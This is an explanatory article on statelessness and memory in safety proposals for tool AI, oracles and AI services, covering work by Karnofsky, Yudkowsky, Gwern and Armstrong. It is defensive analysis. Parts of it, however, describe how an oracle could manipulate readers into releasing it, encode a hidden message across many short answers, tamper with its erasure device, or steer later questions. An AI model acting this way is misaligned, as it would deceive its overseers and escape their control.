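# Statelessness in safety arguments for tool AI, oracles and AI services

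## What it means for an AI system to be stateless

An AI system is stateless when nothing from one use of it carries over to the next. A simple pocket calculator is stateless because its answer to 7 × 8 does not depend on what anybody typed before. Large language models, the programs underneath chatbots, are also stateless on their own, though many products built on them keep some information between uses. Statelessness interests AI safety researchers because several proposals for safe advanced AI describe systems that answer a question or finish a limited job and then stop. Such a system seems to have little opportunity to pursue a long plan of its own. That reassurance comes partly from statelessness and partly from other limits on the system, and the two are easy to confuse.

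Tool AI works out a plan or an answer and displays it, leaving the action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term. His example, according to the forum LessWrong, was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. An oracle is an AI built so that it can affect the world only by answering questions, such as whether a bridge will stand or a proof is sound. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is Eric Drexler's model, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which many limited systems together supply general intelligence. Each service, as Rohin Shah summarizes the report, delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

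A system of that kind is task-bounded, meaning it works on one task with set limits on time, resources and the effects that count toward success. Being task-bounded is different from being stateless. A translation service can keep a glossary from one document to the next and still be task-bounded, and a stateless model will accept a request for a fifty-year plan to dominate world shipping.

### Two formulas

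A stateless component is one whose output depends only on its present input and its fixed weights, the numbers that training has set. As a function,

y = f(x),

where x is the present input (for a language model, the text of the prompt), y is the output, and f is a computation that stays the same from one use to the next. A stateful system needs one more quantity:

(y, m′) = f(x, m).

Here m is what the system has stored before a given use, and m′ is what it has stored afterwards. The m′ of one use becomes the m of the next, so a request in March can affect an answer in June.

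A stateless model can give different answers to the same question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) represents a language model as p(y | x), a probability distribution over continuations of the prompt, and the software then draws one continuation from it. If two users type the same prompt, nothing the first user asked can change the probabilities of the replies the second might get.

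A stateless system can still reason at length, because statelessness concerns only what remains after a call ends. Within a single call, a model may compare alternatives and lay out a plan of a hundred steps. It produces its answer in small pieces, each of which depends on the ones before it, so it needs some working state while it runs. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this state implicit memory and describes it as "typically discarded once inference terminates", that is, when the call ends.

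A stateless model can still hold a lot of information. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three places where information is stored: the weights, which hold a lossy compression of the training data; the context, which is the input of the present call; and external storage, such as logs, user profiles and document indexes. On Lin's account, "stateless" means only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. If the operator later retrains the model on its own logs, f changes, so past uses still leave a trace, but more slowly.

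Now join a model with fixed weights to an outside store. Call the model g. For each request x, some surrounding software searches the store m, picks out a passage r(m, x) that looks relevant, and puts it in front of the model along with the request. The model produces

y = g(x, r(m, x)),

and the software then writes a new version of the store,

m′ = u(m, x, y).

The function g is unchanged, but the steps together take a pair (x, m) and return a pair (y, m′), as in the second formula. The whole system is therefore stateful, even though each call to the model inside it is stateless. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agents in general with a similar pair of equations, one for the action and one for the updated store. Du stresses that these form a loop, since the agent's decisions determine what goes into the store and the store's contents shape later decisions. Du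 also notes that one bad entry can spoil the store for many steps afterwards.

Developers can buy the same kind of model with or without stored state. OpenAI's documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI also offers a conversation object, which it stores under a lasting identifier so that a program can reopen it across sessions, devices or jobs.

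Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that agents built on language models remain stateless whatever scaffolding developers attach, because memory "is just another form of context" and never updates the model. They are right about the model. But customers use the whole system, and its behaviour on Thursday can depend on what happened on Monday. Lin's advice to measure capabilities in the deployed configuration, not the base model, also applies to safety. The premise that a model is stateless supports conclusions about the model, but it supports conclusions about the product only if nobody has added a memory store.

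### What the word "memory" runs together

Writers on the subject use the word in different ways. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) counts any persistent state that training or use writes and that later affects outputs, so the weights qualify. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, reserves it for learning during deployment that outlasts a single session. For safety arguments a different ambiguity does more damage. A "system with memory" tends to suggest a package of four properties:

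- information kept from the past;
- an objective that counts future episodes;
- a path by which an output reaches the system's own later input;
- a trigger that starts the system without a request.

Each of them can occur without the other three.

The plainest kind of state is information that a system keeps. For example, a booking site might ask customers to fill in a form with their passport details and preferred seat, then consult the form at every purchase. Because the site stores this information, its output next year depends on what the customer typed this year. But the site never adds its own output to the form, aims only to complete the present purchase, and does nothing until a customer arrives.

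The objective needs a definition first. An episode is the stretch of activity over which a system's reward or success is counted. It might be one reply, one booking or a month of work; whoever designs the training or the evaluation decides. Let R₁ be the score in the present episode and R₂, R₃ and so on the scores in later ones. A system whose objective is

R₁ + wR₂ + w²R₃ + …

with w greater than zero will give up some success now for enough success later. If w = 0 the objective is myopic: it gives no weight to anything after the present episode. The quantity m appears nowhere in this expression. A stateless component could have learned to recommend hotels whose guests go on to spend more with the company in later years, at some cost to the present guest, and it would need no record of any guest to do so. Another system handles the later sales, and nothing returns to the recommender. The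 reverse combination is just as possible: complete records of the past, and w = 0.

However, a system with a myopic objective can still plan up to a year ahead if the episode lasts a year.

A system's output can affect its later input entirely through events outside the system. For example, a traveller might copy an itinerary from the system into the next request and ask for changes. Each call still has the form y = f(x), but the second x contains the first y. Output can also affect later input even when nobody copies any text. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises the possibility that a question-answering system's replies could manipulate its users into asking easy and useless questions. The earlier output would then shape the later input through the users' choices, and deleting the system's own records would not prevent this.

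A timer can trigger a stateless model without anyone making a request at the time. For example, every morning at seven, a timer could send the model the day's fares with an instruction to list the cheapest, and the list would appear on an office screen. The model keeps nothing from the run, what the screen shows is not fed back into it, and any score is for that day's list only.

These four features contribute to a long-running plan in different ways. An objective that gives weight to the future (w above zero) gives the system a reason to sacrifice something now. A path to later inputs gives it a way to carry out the plan, since one call can leave instructions for another. Kept information makes the plan better informed, and a trigger lets the system run without waiting for a person. A safety argument may depend on the absence of one feature in particular and hold even if the others are present,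 so it matters a great deal whether a proposal rules out remembering the past or giving weight to the future.

### One travel-booking service in three versions

In the simplest kind of stateless system, a traveller types "London to Lisbon, out on Friday, back on Sunday, under £150" and a language model, given current fares, returns three options. The traveller picks one and pays on the airline's site. The model was trained with each reply scored separately. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a traveller who dislikes early flights has to say so every time.

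That is tiresome, and it causes bigger problems in longer work. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a test of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, the completion rate fell from over 80 per cent to roughly 45 per cent when an agent with active memory was replaced by one that relied only on a long context. Developers who add memory usually want gains like this.

The second version therefore has retrieval memory, a store of past text or facts from which software selects items to add to the model's later inputs. After each exchange, the service saves the traveller's messages and its own replies. When the traveller next asks about Lisbon, the software finds the saved passages that best match the request, perhaps "refused the 6 a.m. departure", and adds them to the prompt. The selection is imperfect. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems on programming tasks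 with shared histories. The strongest, MemOS, got 79 per cent of the shared material to every related task at the first recall, and another, Mem0, got 58 per cent. A saved remark can thus have no effect for months and then be added to the prompt when a request happens to resemble it.

The third version has a persistent workspace of files, notes or task lists that the system can read and change, and that remain between sessions. One file lists the traveller's preferences. Another holds open tasks, including "check the Lisbon fare every hour until 1 May; book if it drops below £90; then delete this line". Each hour, a scheduler starts the model, which reads the files, looks up the fare, and either books or writes down the price and stops. Products such as OpenClaw, which gives a language model files, a schedule and messaging, work similarly.

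A workspace influences later sessions more consistently than retrieval does. In a chat, as Zhang and colleagues explain, each question is new and the software decides each time what to read. In a lasting project, the project itself determines most of the relevant material, so many sessions may start from the same rule files and by-products of the agent's earlier work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds checkpoints to these materials, from which an interrupted job can resume. But a file affects a session only if something loads it. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent, identical rules under two file names, one of which the program ignores. Under the ignored name, compliance with three of the nine rules they tested dropped from four runs in four to none.

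| | Single calls | Retrieval memory | Workspace and scheduler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information kept from the past | No | Yes | Yes |
| Objective that counts future episodes | No | No | No |
| Output reaches the system's own later input | Only if the traveller copies it | Yes, through saved replies | Yes, through its own notes |
| Starts without a request | No | No | Yes |

The workspace version gets a "No" even though the fare watch runs for weeks, because success there means one booking below £90. The whole watch is a single episode of hundreds of hourly sessions, ending with the purchase. The answer would be different if the service booked a more expensive flight because that airline's data feed would make next year's searches easier. It would then be trading success in this episode for success in another. The files and the scheduler don't produce such a preference by themselves,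 but training might, and so might a carelessly worded line in the task list, such as "keep this customer with us".

### What would count as unified agency

A system has unified agency when it pursues the same aims across tasks and over time, with its parts coordinated to serve those aims. Memory alone is not enough. A service that recalls a customer's preference for an aisle seat on every trip is consistent about seats, but that doesn't make it a unified agent, since a paper form can record the same preference.

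Perrier and Bennett set out four conditions that they consider necessary, but not sufficient, for calling something an agent. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, it must keep its identity through a session, it must remain recognisably the same from one running copy to another, and its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other. They doubt that agents built on language models reliably meet these conditions, because small changes in wording can change the output substantially and because several agents may share one model while drawing on different or overlapping stores. Their doubts are a reason to question the assumption that a shared store is enough to make many calls into one agent, but they do not show that this could never happen. Perrier and Bennett treat the extent of the problem as largely an empirical matter.

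In the travel service, the evidence would have to be something like the fare search, the payment step and the calendar all beginning to favour whatever keeps the traveller dependent on the service. This would happen across unrelated trips, and notes from one session would direct later sessions to continue. An investigator could delete the notes and see whether the aim returns. If it does not, the aim depended on the notes in the workspace. That result would not show that the service lacks the aim, since the service as a whole still acts on it when the notes are in place, but it would show which part to change.

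## Karnofsky's tool AI: showing a plan instead of carrying it out

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual work. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent. A LessWrong post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), reprints that part of the critique. In it Karnofsky describes two programs, an agent and a tool, that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A in a form the user can follow, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well.

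In the case of Google Maps, P might be the shortness of the drive, and D the road map and traffic figures. The program scores several routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky concedes that one could fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) to what Google Maps does, as one could to any behaviour, but the program does not work by maximizing one, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. He adds that the same system can often either show its results or act on them. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

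Karnofsky went further and said that the tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work". One reason was that practically all existing software runs as a tool or easily could. The other was that intelligence seemed to him, though he was "not highly confident", to consist of considering possible actions and scoring them, both of which come before any action. If programmers can separate scoring actions from executing them, they can leave out the execution. This forecast could be wrong even if the safety claim is right, since tools could be much safer than agents and still lose the market to them.

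### What the person in the middle does

The safety claim depends on the person who reads the plan, because a terrible plan does no harm until somebody carries it out. Karnofsky and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had argued about a "Google Maps AGI" by email a year earlier, and they agreed that a greedy or malicious user could do enormous damage with one (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky expected it to be safe with a well-meaning user who let others check his actions.

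Memory plays almost no part in Karnofsky's argument. By his definition, a route planner that stores every trip its owner has taken since 2015 is still a tool if it only displays routes, while a stateless model whose output goes straight to a bank as a payment order is an agent. His only remark related to stored state is that a tool takes its data, D, as fixed. He was answering the worry that a program that needed better data would go out and get it. He replied that a tool works with the data it has and, if more would help, displays a recommendation to collect more. D is therefore fixed during one calculation but can change between calculations. Karnofsky also expected people to let a tool gather data more freely over time, dropping particular steps of human review once experience had shown them to be unnecessary.

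Karnofsky was much firmer about the future. P may concern something twenty years away, so a tool can produce a very long-term plan. On his account, a tool can also remember any amount, as long as it has no aim of its own that carries over from one question to the next.

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, gives a case in which a human reader clearly helps. Suppose the plan is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the human race. An agent could simply start killing, but people following the plan by hand would become suspicious after the second killing at the latest, and stop. This protection depends on the people's memory, not the tool's, because they can connect the second step with the first.

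Armstrong, an Oxford researcher at the time, concluded from his own example that if a tool ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed, plans that people would abandon halfway will score badly. The highest-ranked plans will then be ones that nobody will want to stop, or that nobody can stop in time. Plans also tend to work better when a very capable adviser is available, so the ranking favours plans that bring the users back for more advice. This can happen even if the tool has no stored state and no wants, because a single calculation can favour a plan that includes a hundred later consultations.

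### Four mornings of good advice

Ordinary advice can go wrong in a series too, with no sinister plan anywhere. Suppose that 5,000 people drive to the same city each morning. The motorway takes 30 minutes however many cars use it. A lane through a village takes 15 minutes when it is empty and another minute for every 200 cars, so that with n cars it takes

15 + n/200 minutes.

At first the 1,000 villagers use the lane, which takes them 20 minutes, and the other 4,000 drivers use the motorway. Then a route planner comes on the market. Every morning it reads the previous day's travel times, shows each driver the quicker road, and stores nothing. On each of the first four days, 500 more motorway drivers follow its advice and switch to the lane, and those who have already switched stay there.

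| Day | Saving the planner shows | Cars on the lane | Actual time on the lane | Driving time of all 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | | 1,000 | 20 min | 140,000 min |
| 1 | 10 min | 1,500 | 22.5 min | 138,750 min |
| 2 | 7.5 min | 2,000 | 25 min | 140,000 min |
| 3 | 5 min | 2,500 | 27.5 min | 143,750 min |
| 4 | 2.5 min | 3,000 | 30 min | 150,000 min |

By the fourth day the lane is no quicker than the motorway. The 2,000 drivers who switched are back to 30 minutes, and the villagers together lose about 167 hours every morning, ten minutes each. Each driver approved a plan that was sensible at the time, because the previous day's figures showed a saving, and until the fourth day each new group did save time. A reviewer who looked at any single recommendation would have approved it.

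The planner stores nothing from one day to the next, so wiping its memory every night would have no effect. Its advice still affects its later input, because each morning's data set D depends on how many people followed the previous day's advice.

Freezing the data would be worse. A planner that kept using the original figures would keep showing a ten-minute saving. If drivers kept believing it, all 5,000 would be on the lane by the eighth day, taking 40 minutes each. A tool that gives advice about a changing world needs fresh data, which will include the effects of its advice.

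One remedy is to score the planner on everybody's driving time over a month. It would then stop recommending the lane after the first day, when total driving time is lowest, even though this denies the second day's drivers a five-minute saving for the sake of later mornings. That is sensible traffic management, but it lengthens the episode from one trip to a month and rewards the planner for choosing today's advice for its effect on later days. The other remedy is to have an official keep the daily totals and overrule the planner when they rise. A person then does the remembering and plans for next week, which is much closer to what Karnofsky had in mind.

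Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives Google Maps and Waze as real examples of this effect. They exist so that countless drivers will act on their advice, which changes the traffic. Advice that is best for each driver can produce Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey slower. Gwern reports that people in many places, especially Los Angeles, regularly accuse the apps of this.

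### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that the tool sounds simple only because Karnofsky described it in English. To build one, programmers would need four things that nobody knew how to write: a way to grasp what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a way to explain the result.

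Building the planner is harder than the Google Maps example suggests. Even for a Rubik's cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To outdo people at problems like this, a planner would have to do original computer science within Karnofsky's first step. Explaining the plan is also hard. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the doctors may have no way to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. They would then have to trust the plan without checking it, so their approval would protect them much less.

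Yudkowsky took one example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that he will certainly die of it soon. The machine has predicted that this answer will drive him to suicide, which counts as a complete success by its measure because it eliminates the disease at no cost.

Whether this could happen to Karnofsky's tool depends on what exactly the program maximizes. In his version it picks the action with the highest score, supposing that someone carries it out, and then displays the winner:

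A = the action that maximizes P, given D; then display A.

In the patient's case the program picks its words for their effect:

s = the message that maximizes P once the reader has seen it.

Karnofsky's tool has the first form. In the comments under the reply, he said that the display should use a fixed procedure not driven by a utility function. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure would work, because every plan has countless effects and an explanation has to select the ones people care about. He imagined two ways of getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know she values the music may not mention the difference. Karnofsky replied that software engineers overcome this kind of difficulty all the time, as when Google Maps presents calculations that nobody could read in raw form as a map that anyone can read.

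Both of them have turned out partly right. Yudkowsky expected the understanding of human wishes to be a very deep problem, but language models have made it much easier than he suggested for everyday requests. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) observed that ChatGPT already applied plenty of common sense to its instructions and avoided absurdly literal readings. However, chatbots lack the fixed display that Karnofsky relied on. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the wording towards whatever readers approve of. Armstrong had warned that any system which judges its summaries by human reactions could produce manipulative ones. Today's explanations come from something closer to the second formula than to the first, though this does not mean that chatbots are plotting against their users.

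Removing the AI's memory would not answer Yudkowsky's objection. The patient asks one question and gets one answer, and the harm is done before anything could pass to a later session. Armstrong's work on oracles that gain nothing from influencing their readers targets the incentive directly.

### Why people might stop using tools

Tallinn objected in the emails that a tool is never far from being an agent, because a programmer only has to add a main loop that queries the planner for the best next step, carries it out and repeats. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the planner for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop was probably trivial, but he did not expect people to do it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to the controls of your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable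 person".

The loop removes the person and, if the result of each step goes into the next request, also gives the system a running record of its own work.

Gwern argues that competition makes the loop very tempting, because a slow person limits a fast process. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, then speeding up everything else, even infinitely, makes the whole job at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program in which human oversight takes half the time, so speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. The person's share of the total time also grows as the machine improves. If a machine takes ten minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to check the result, dropping the check saves 9 per cent of the total time. If a later machine does the task in six seconds, dropping the same check saves 91 per cent.

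People may also stop being useful for checking a program's suggestions. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

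Chess suits this argument unusually well, though, because the rules settle what counts as winning. A shopper has not fully decided what counts as a good purchase until she sees what is on offer, and the money is hers. Her approval provides information and consent that a faster program cannot. Gwern's argument probably predicts well where people will first stop approving each action, which is where checking is slow and mistakes do little harm or are easy to see. It is a weaker guide to large payments. Gwern allows that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, or stop it in places, but holds that the pressure to remove human approval will never go away.

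Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in recorded human games, then surpassed every human by playing against itself. However, many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the program, such as deciding which part of an image to examine closely or how long to compute. These make a system more intelligent without letting it affect anything outside, and a tool can have them all. Self-play also happens during training, and a finished Go program can show its move and let a person place the stone. So the argument gives developers a strong reason to train systems by letting them act, but much less reason to let the finished system act without asking. Armstrong's worry applies here, since a system sold as a tool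 might keep aims it picked up in training.

### Dots and Muse

For some years the forecast looked rather good. The most capable general systems of the early 2020s were chatbots, which produced text and left any action to the user. One commenter in the 2023 discussion credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing this, but thought Gwern was turning out to be right, because developers were making the chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

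By late 2026, companies are selling AI agents to consumers. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts Muse with chatbots, which answer questions but take no action for the user. Muse sends emails and books travel, and Meta advertises that it also fills in forms and negotiates. Later that month OpenAI released Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots cost $100 a month at first, and that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20.

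The "default picture" has failed as a forecast of what companies would build, and so has Karnofsky's guess that reasonable people would not be tempted. His safety claim still stands, because the sale of a product that acts does not show that looking before acting is bad advice. He had also described a gradual route to more automation, in which people give a system more freedom as they gain experience with it. OpenAI's release looked a little like that. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company had begun with a small group partly because the feature used so much computing power and partly to learn how people would use it.

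American users still approve what a Dot buys, through a wallet described in Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. But an approval now covers less of the work than it did in Karnofsky's picture, where the user asked a question, looked at the options and changed the settings. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner agrees. By the time the owner decides about the refund, the Dot has already decided what to watch, which policy to read and whether to raise the matter. It could not have done so without a record of the purchase.

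OpenAI says that Dots take on "ongoing responsibilities" and learn what matters to their users. Like the workspace version of the travel service, they keep information and can start without a request. Neither feature by itself makes them favour later jobs over the present one. But the data set D now grows with use, and much of the new data comes from the Dot's own earlier work.

Software now does some of the checking. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, reports that a separate agent called Sentinel helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without its user's approval. Sentinel should catch a purchase nobody asked for, but it would not catch the kind of drift that filled the village lane, because the drivers there had approved every step.

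## Armstrong's question-answering oracles and the rule of one question at a time

Karnofsky counted on the person who reads a plan to stop a bad one. Researchers on question-answering oracles worried that a clever enough system could persuade that person to go along with it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, cites five informal games in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and other people played its gatekeepers. A gatekeeper who kept him in would receive $10. He persuaded three of the five to let him out, using only argument. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that a text-only channel is less secure than it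 sounds.

The 2012 paper therefore analysed precautions that operators could add to the box, and the companion paper summarised them. Operators can confine the machine physically and restrict its answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". They can also reset it after each run, run it inside layers of simulated computers, or give it less information. Armstrong ranked resetting as the most useful of these last three because it "prevents certain types of long term plans from emerging". He expected more from research on the system's motivation.

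So forgetting was an extra precaution in this proposal, and "certain types" is a fair hedge. A reset returns the oracle to an earlier saved state and erases whatever it has learned since, which defeats any plan that depends on remembering how the reader reacted to an earlier answer. But the oracle can also learn from the questions themselves, and Armstrong warns that a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any of them. A freshly reset oracle asked "We followed your last recommendation and closed the Leeds factory; what next?" would learn that it had given advice before and that people had acted on it. A reset also comes too late to stop a plan that needs only one answer.

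### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned to the oracle's motivation. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, after which it would collect the maximum reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give that output whatever the question. Their first remedy, the counterfactual oracle, changes the conditions under which an answer can earn a reward.

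Suppose the operators want to know F, the price of a company's shares in three months.

1. The oracle produces a forecast, o.
2. A random device decides whether an "erasure" takes place. Call this event E and its probability p, which might be 1 in 100.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read o.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, looks up the share price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

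The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts that gives the best expected score to an honest one. A common choice is S = −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Let μ be the expected share price if nobody reads the forecast, and v the variance of the price in that case. The expected reward is then

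−p [v + (μ − o)²].

Nobody reads o when there is an erasure, so o cannot change μ or v. The oracle can reduce only (μ − o)², which it does by answering μ.

Suppose the oracle instead produces a message that would persuade its readers to release it. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, people read the message, but even if it persuades them, the reward for that episode is already fixed at zero. The remaining time, nobody reads it, and an automatic system compares it with a share price and gives it a very low score. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts it, whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked worlds, the actual one and one where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the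 oracle gains nothing by changing the actual one.

The argument holds only if the automatic marker cannot be manipulated and the answer has no effect on the random device. Under the squared-error rule, the oracle's reward is exactly zero when people read its answer, and zero at best and usually less when the answer is erased. An oracle that could influence the device would therefore do better by preventing erasures.

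The argument does not need the oracle to forget anything. No stored state appears in R, and an oracle with a transcript of every question since its construction would still do best by answering μ. Nor does it have to take questions singly. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a whole batch, with the reward

R = I_E [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)].

Adding up the scores is harmless here because one erasure applies to the whole batch, so people read either all the answers, after the reward is settled, or none of them. The rule actually requires that nobody read an answer while it can still affect a future reward.

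The design inconveniences its operators in two ways. After an erasure, they must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle's best forecast would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and the influence that the design removes would return. They must also carry out whatever they asked about, even when an erasure has hidden the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, they must still test it, or there will be no result to score the oracle's answer against.

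Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that loses no answers. The answer is erased only in the oracle's planning model, where people always see a blank screen, while real people always see the answer. The oracle must therefore predict how people react to a blank screen, though its records contain no such case. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people saw the answer to an unrelated question, since that gave them as little information about the current question as a blank screen would.

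### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried out the counterfactual oracle on 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became

0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast).

The oracle was a small neural network that received the company's number and learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on public forecasts. For example, if a company would have made 6, the trained network forecasts 6, but after the public reads the forecast, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If questions are spread evenly over the companies, the formula gives an average squared error of about 19 for public forecasts, or a typical miss of more than 4.

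The experiment shows that a system can learn from erased episodes alone, and it measures the resulting inaccuracy. It does not test safety, because the network could not have manipulated anybody.

A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions for this reason. A person who asks a question knows that she will read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes a world in which she never read it. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also see the answer. An answer of 10 per cent might make itself true, and so might an answer of 90 per cent. An oracle that chose between them would be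 deciding her future, and it might come to favour whichever outcome is easier to predict.

Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities. A fixed mathematical rule would select the set, so the oracle would have nothing to choose. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) still has the oracle report a single probability, and looks for better ways to score it when publishing it changes the outcome.

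How much the objection matters depends on the question. The founder wants to know what will happen once her investors have read the forecast, which a counterfactual oracle cannot predict. But someone who asks about floods wants to know what will happen if nobody does anything. As Holtman points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted harm.

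### A short list of permitted answers

With Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer, and the protection comes from limiting what an answer can be. The operators draw up a list L and make sure that no answer on it could lead to the oracle's release. One way is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. L might also be the companies on a stock exchange, with the question being whose shares will do best next week. If the oracle's choice finishes in place r, the reward is

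R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

Here the oracle can gain from influencing its readers, because they may buy the shares it names and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. They recommend questions whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had said nothing. In either case, one answer can do no more harm than the worst item on the list.

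That limit applies to one answer at a time, so they call it "crucial" that the reward be episodic and cover only the next output. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

They illustrate the problem with two oracles. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 2⁵ = 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. However, checking that each of the 32 short answers is safe doesn't show that all 1,024 combinations are. If the operators can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second, there is no problem. If they can judge only the complete answer, the first oracle's reward is still undecided when the second one replies, and each could supply half of a message that gets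 both released. Drexler discusses whether separate systems would cooperate in this way. A single oracle whose reward covers both questions could do something similar without a partner.

One hundred 5-bit answers carry 500 bits, enough to select one of about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ messages. Thirty-two symbols are enough for the alphabet, a space and some punctuation, so 100 answers could spell out a sentence of 100 characters. Operators who would never let the oracle write a sentence could therefore receive one spread across many answers. Armstrong's earlier suggestion of limiting answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would only slow this process. Each such answer carries at most 1.58 bits, so the same sentence would take at least 316 questions.

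Five hundred bits is an upper limit, though, because the oracle is also supposed to answer correctly. It can choose freely only when two answers are about equally good. If that happens with one question in five, 100 answers give it 20 choices between two options, or 20 bits, enough to encode four letters. To send more, it would have to give some worse answers and lose reward on them. An oracle with an episodic reward has no reason to accept that loss, but one whose reward is summed over the whole series might.

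Spot checks are not much help against such a message. In the companion paper, Armstrong suggests testing a random selection of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. If 1,000 answers all pass, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are wrong. But the answers that make up a hidden message could all be correct. Somebody would still have to put the letters together, and a log of all the answers makes this easier.

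### What fails when the reward covers many questions

A more ordinary danger than hidden sentences is that an answer people read today can make tomorrow's question easier. This affects the counterfactual oracle too. Suppose an airline asks one every Monday how many seats it will sell on its Lisbon flight that week. The honest forecast is 120. If the managers read that, they carry on as usual, and next week's sales have a variance of 100. If they read 123, they decide that demand is strong enough to offer a block of seats to a tour operator, which makes next week's sales much easier to predict, with a variance of only 4.

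Under an episodic reward, a forecast of 123 is simply a mistake. Its squared error is 3² = 9, so with an erasure probability of 1 in 100, it lowers the oracle's expected reward by 0.09.

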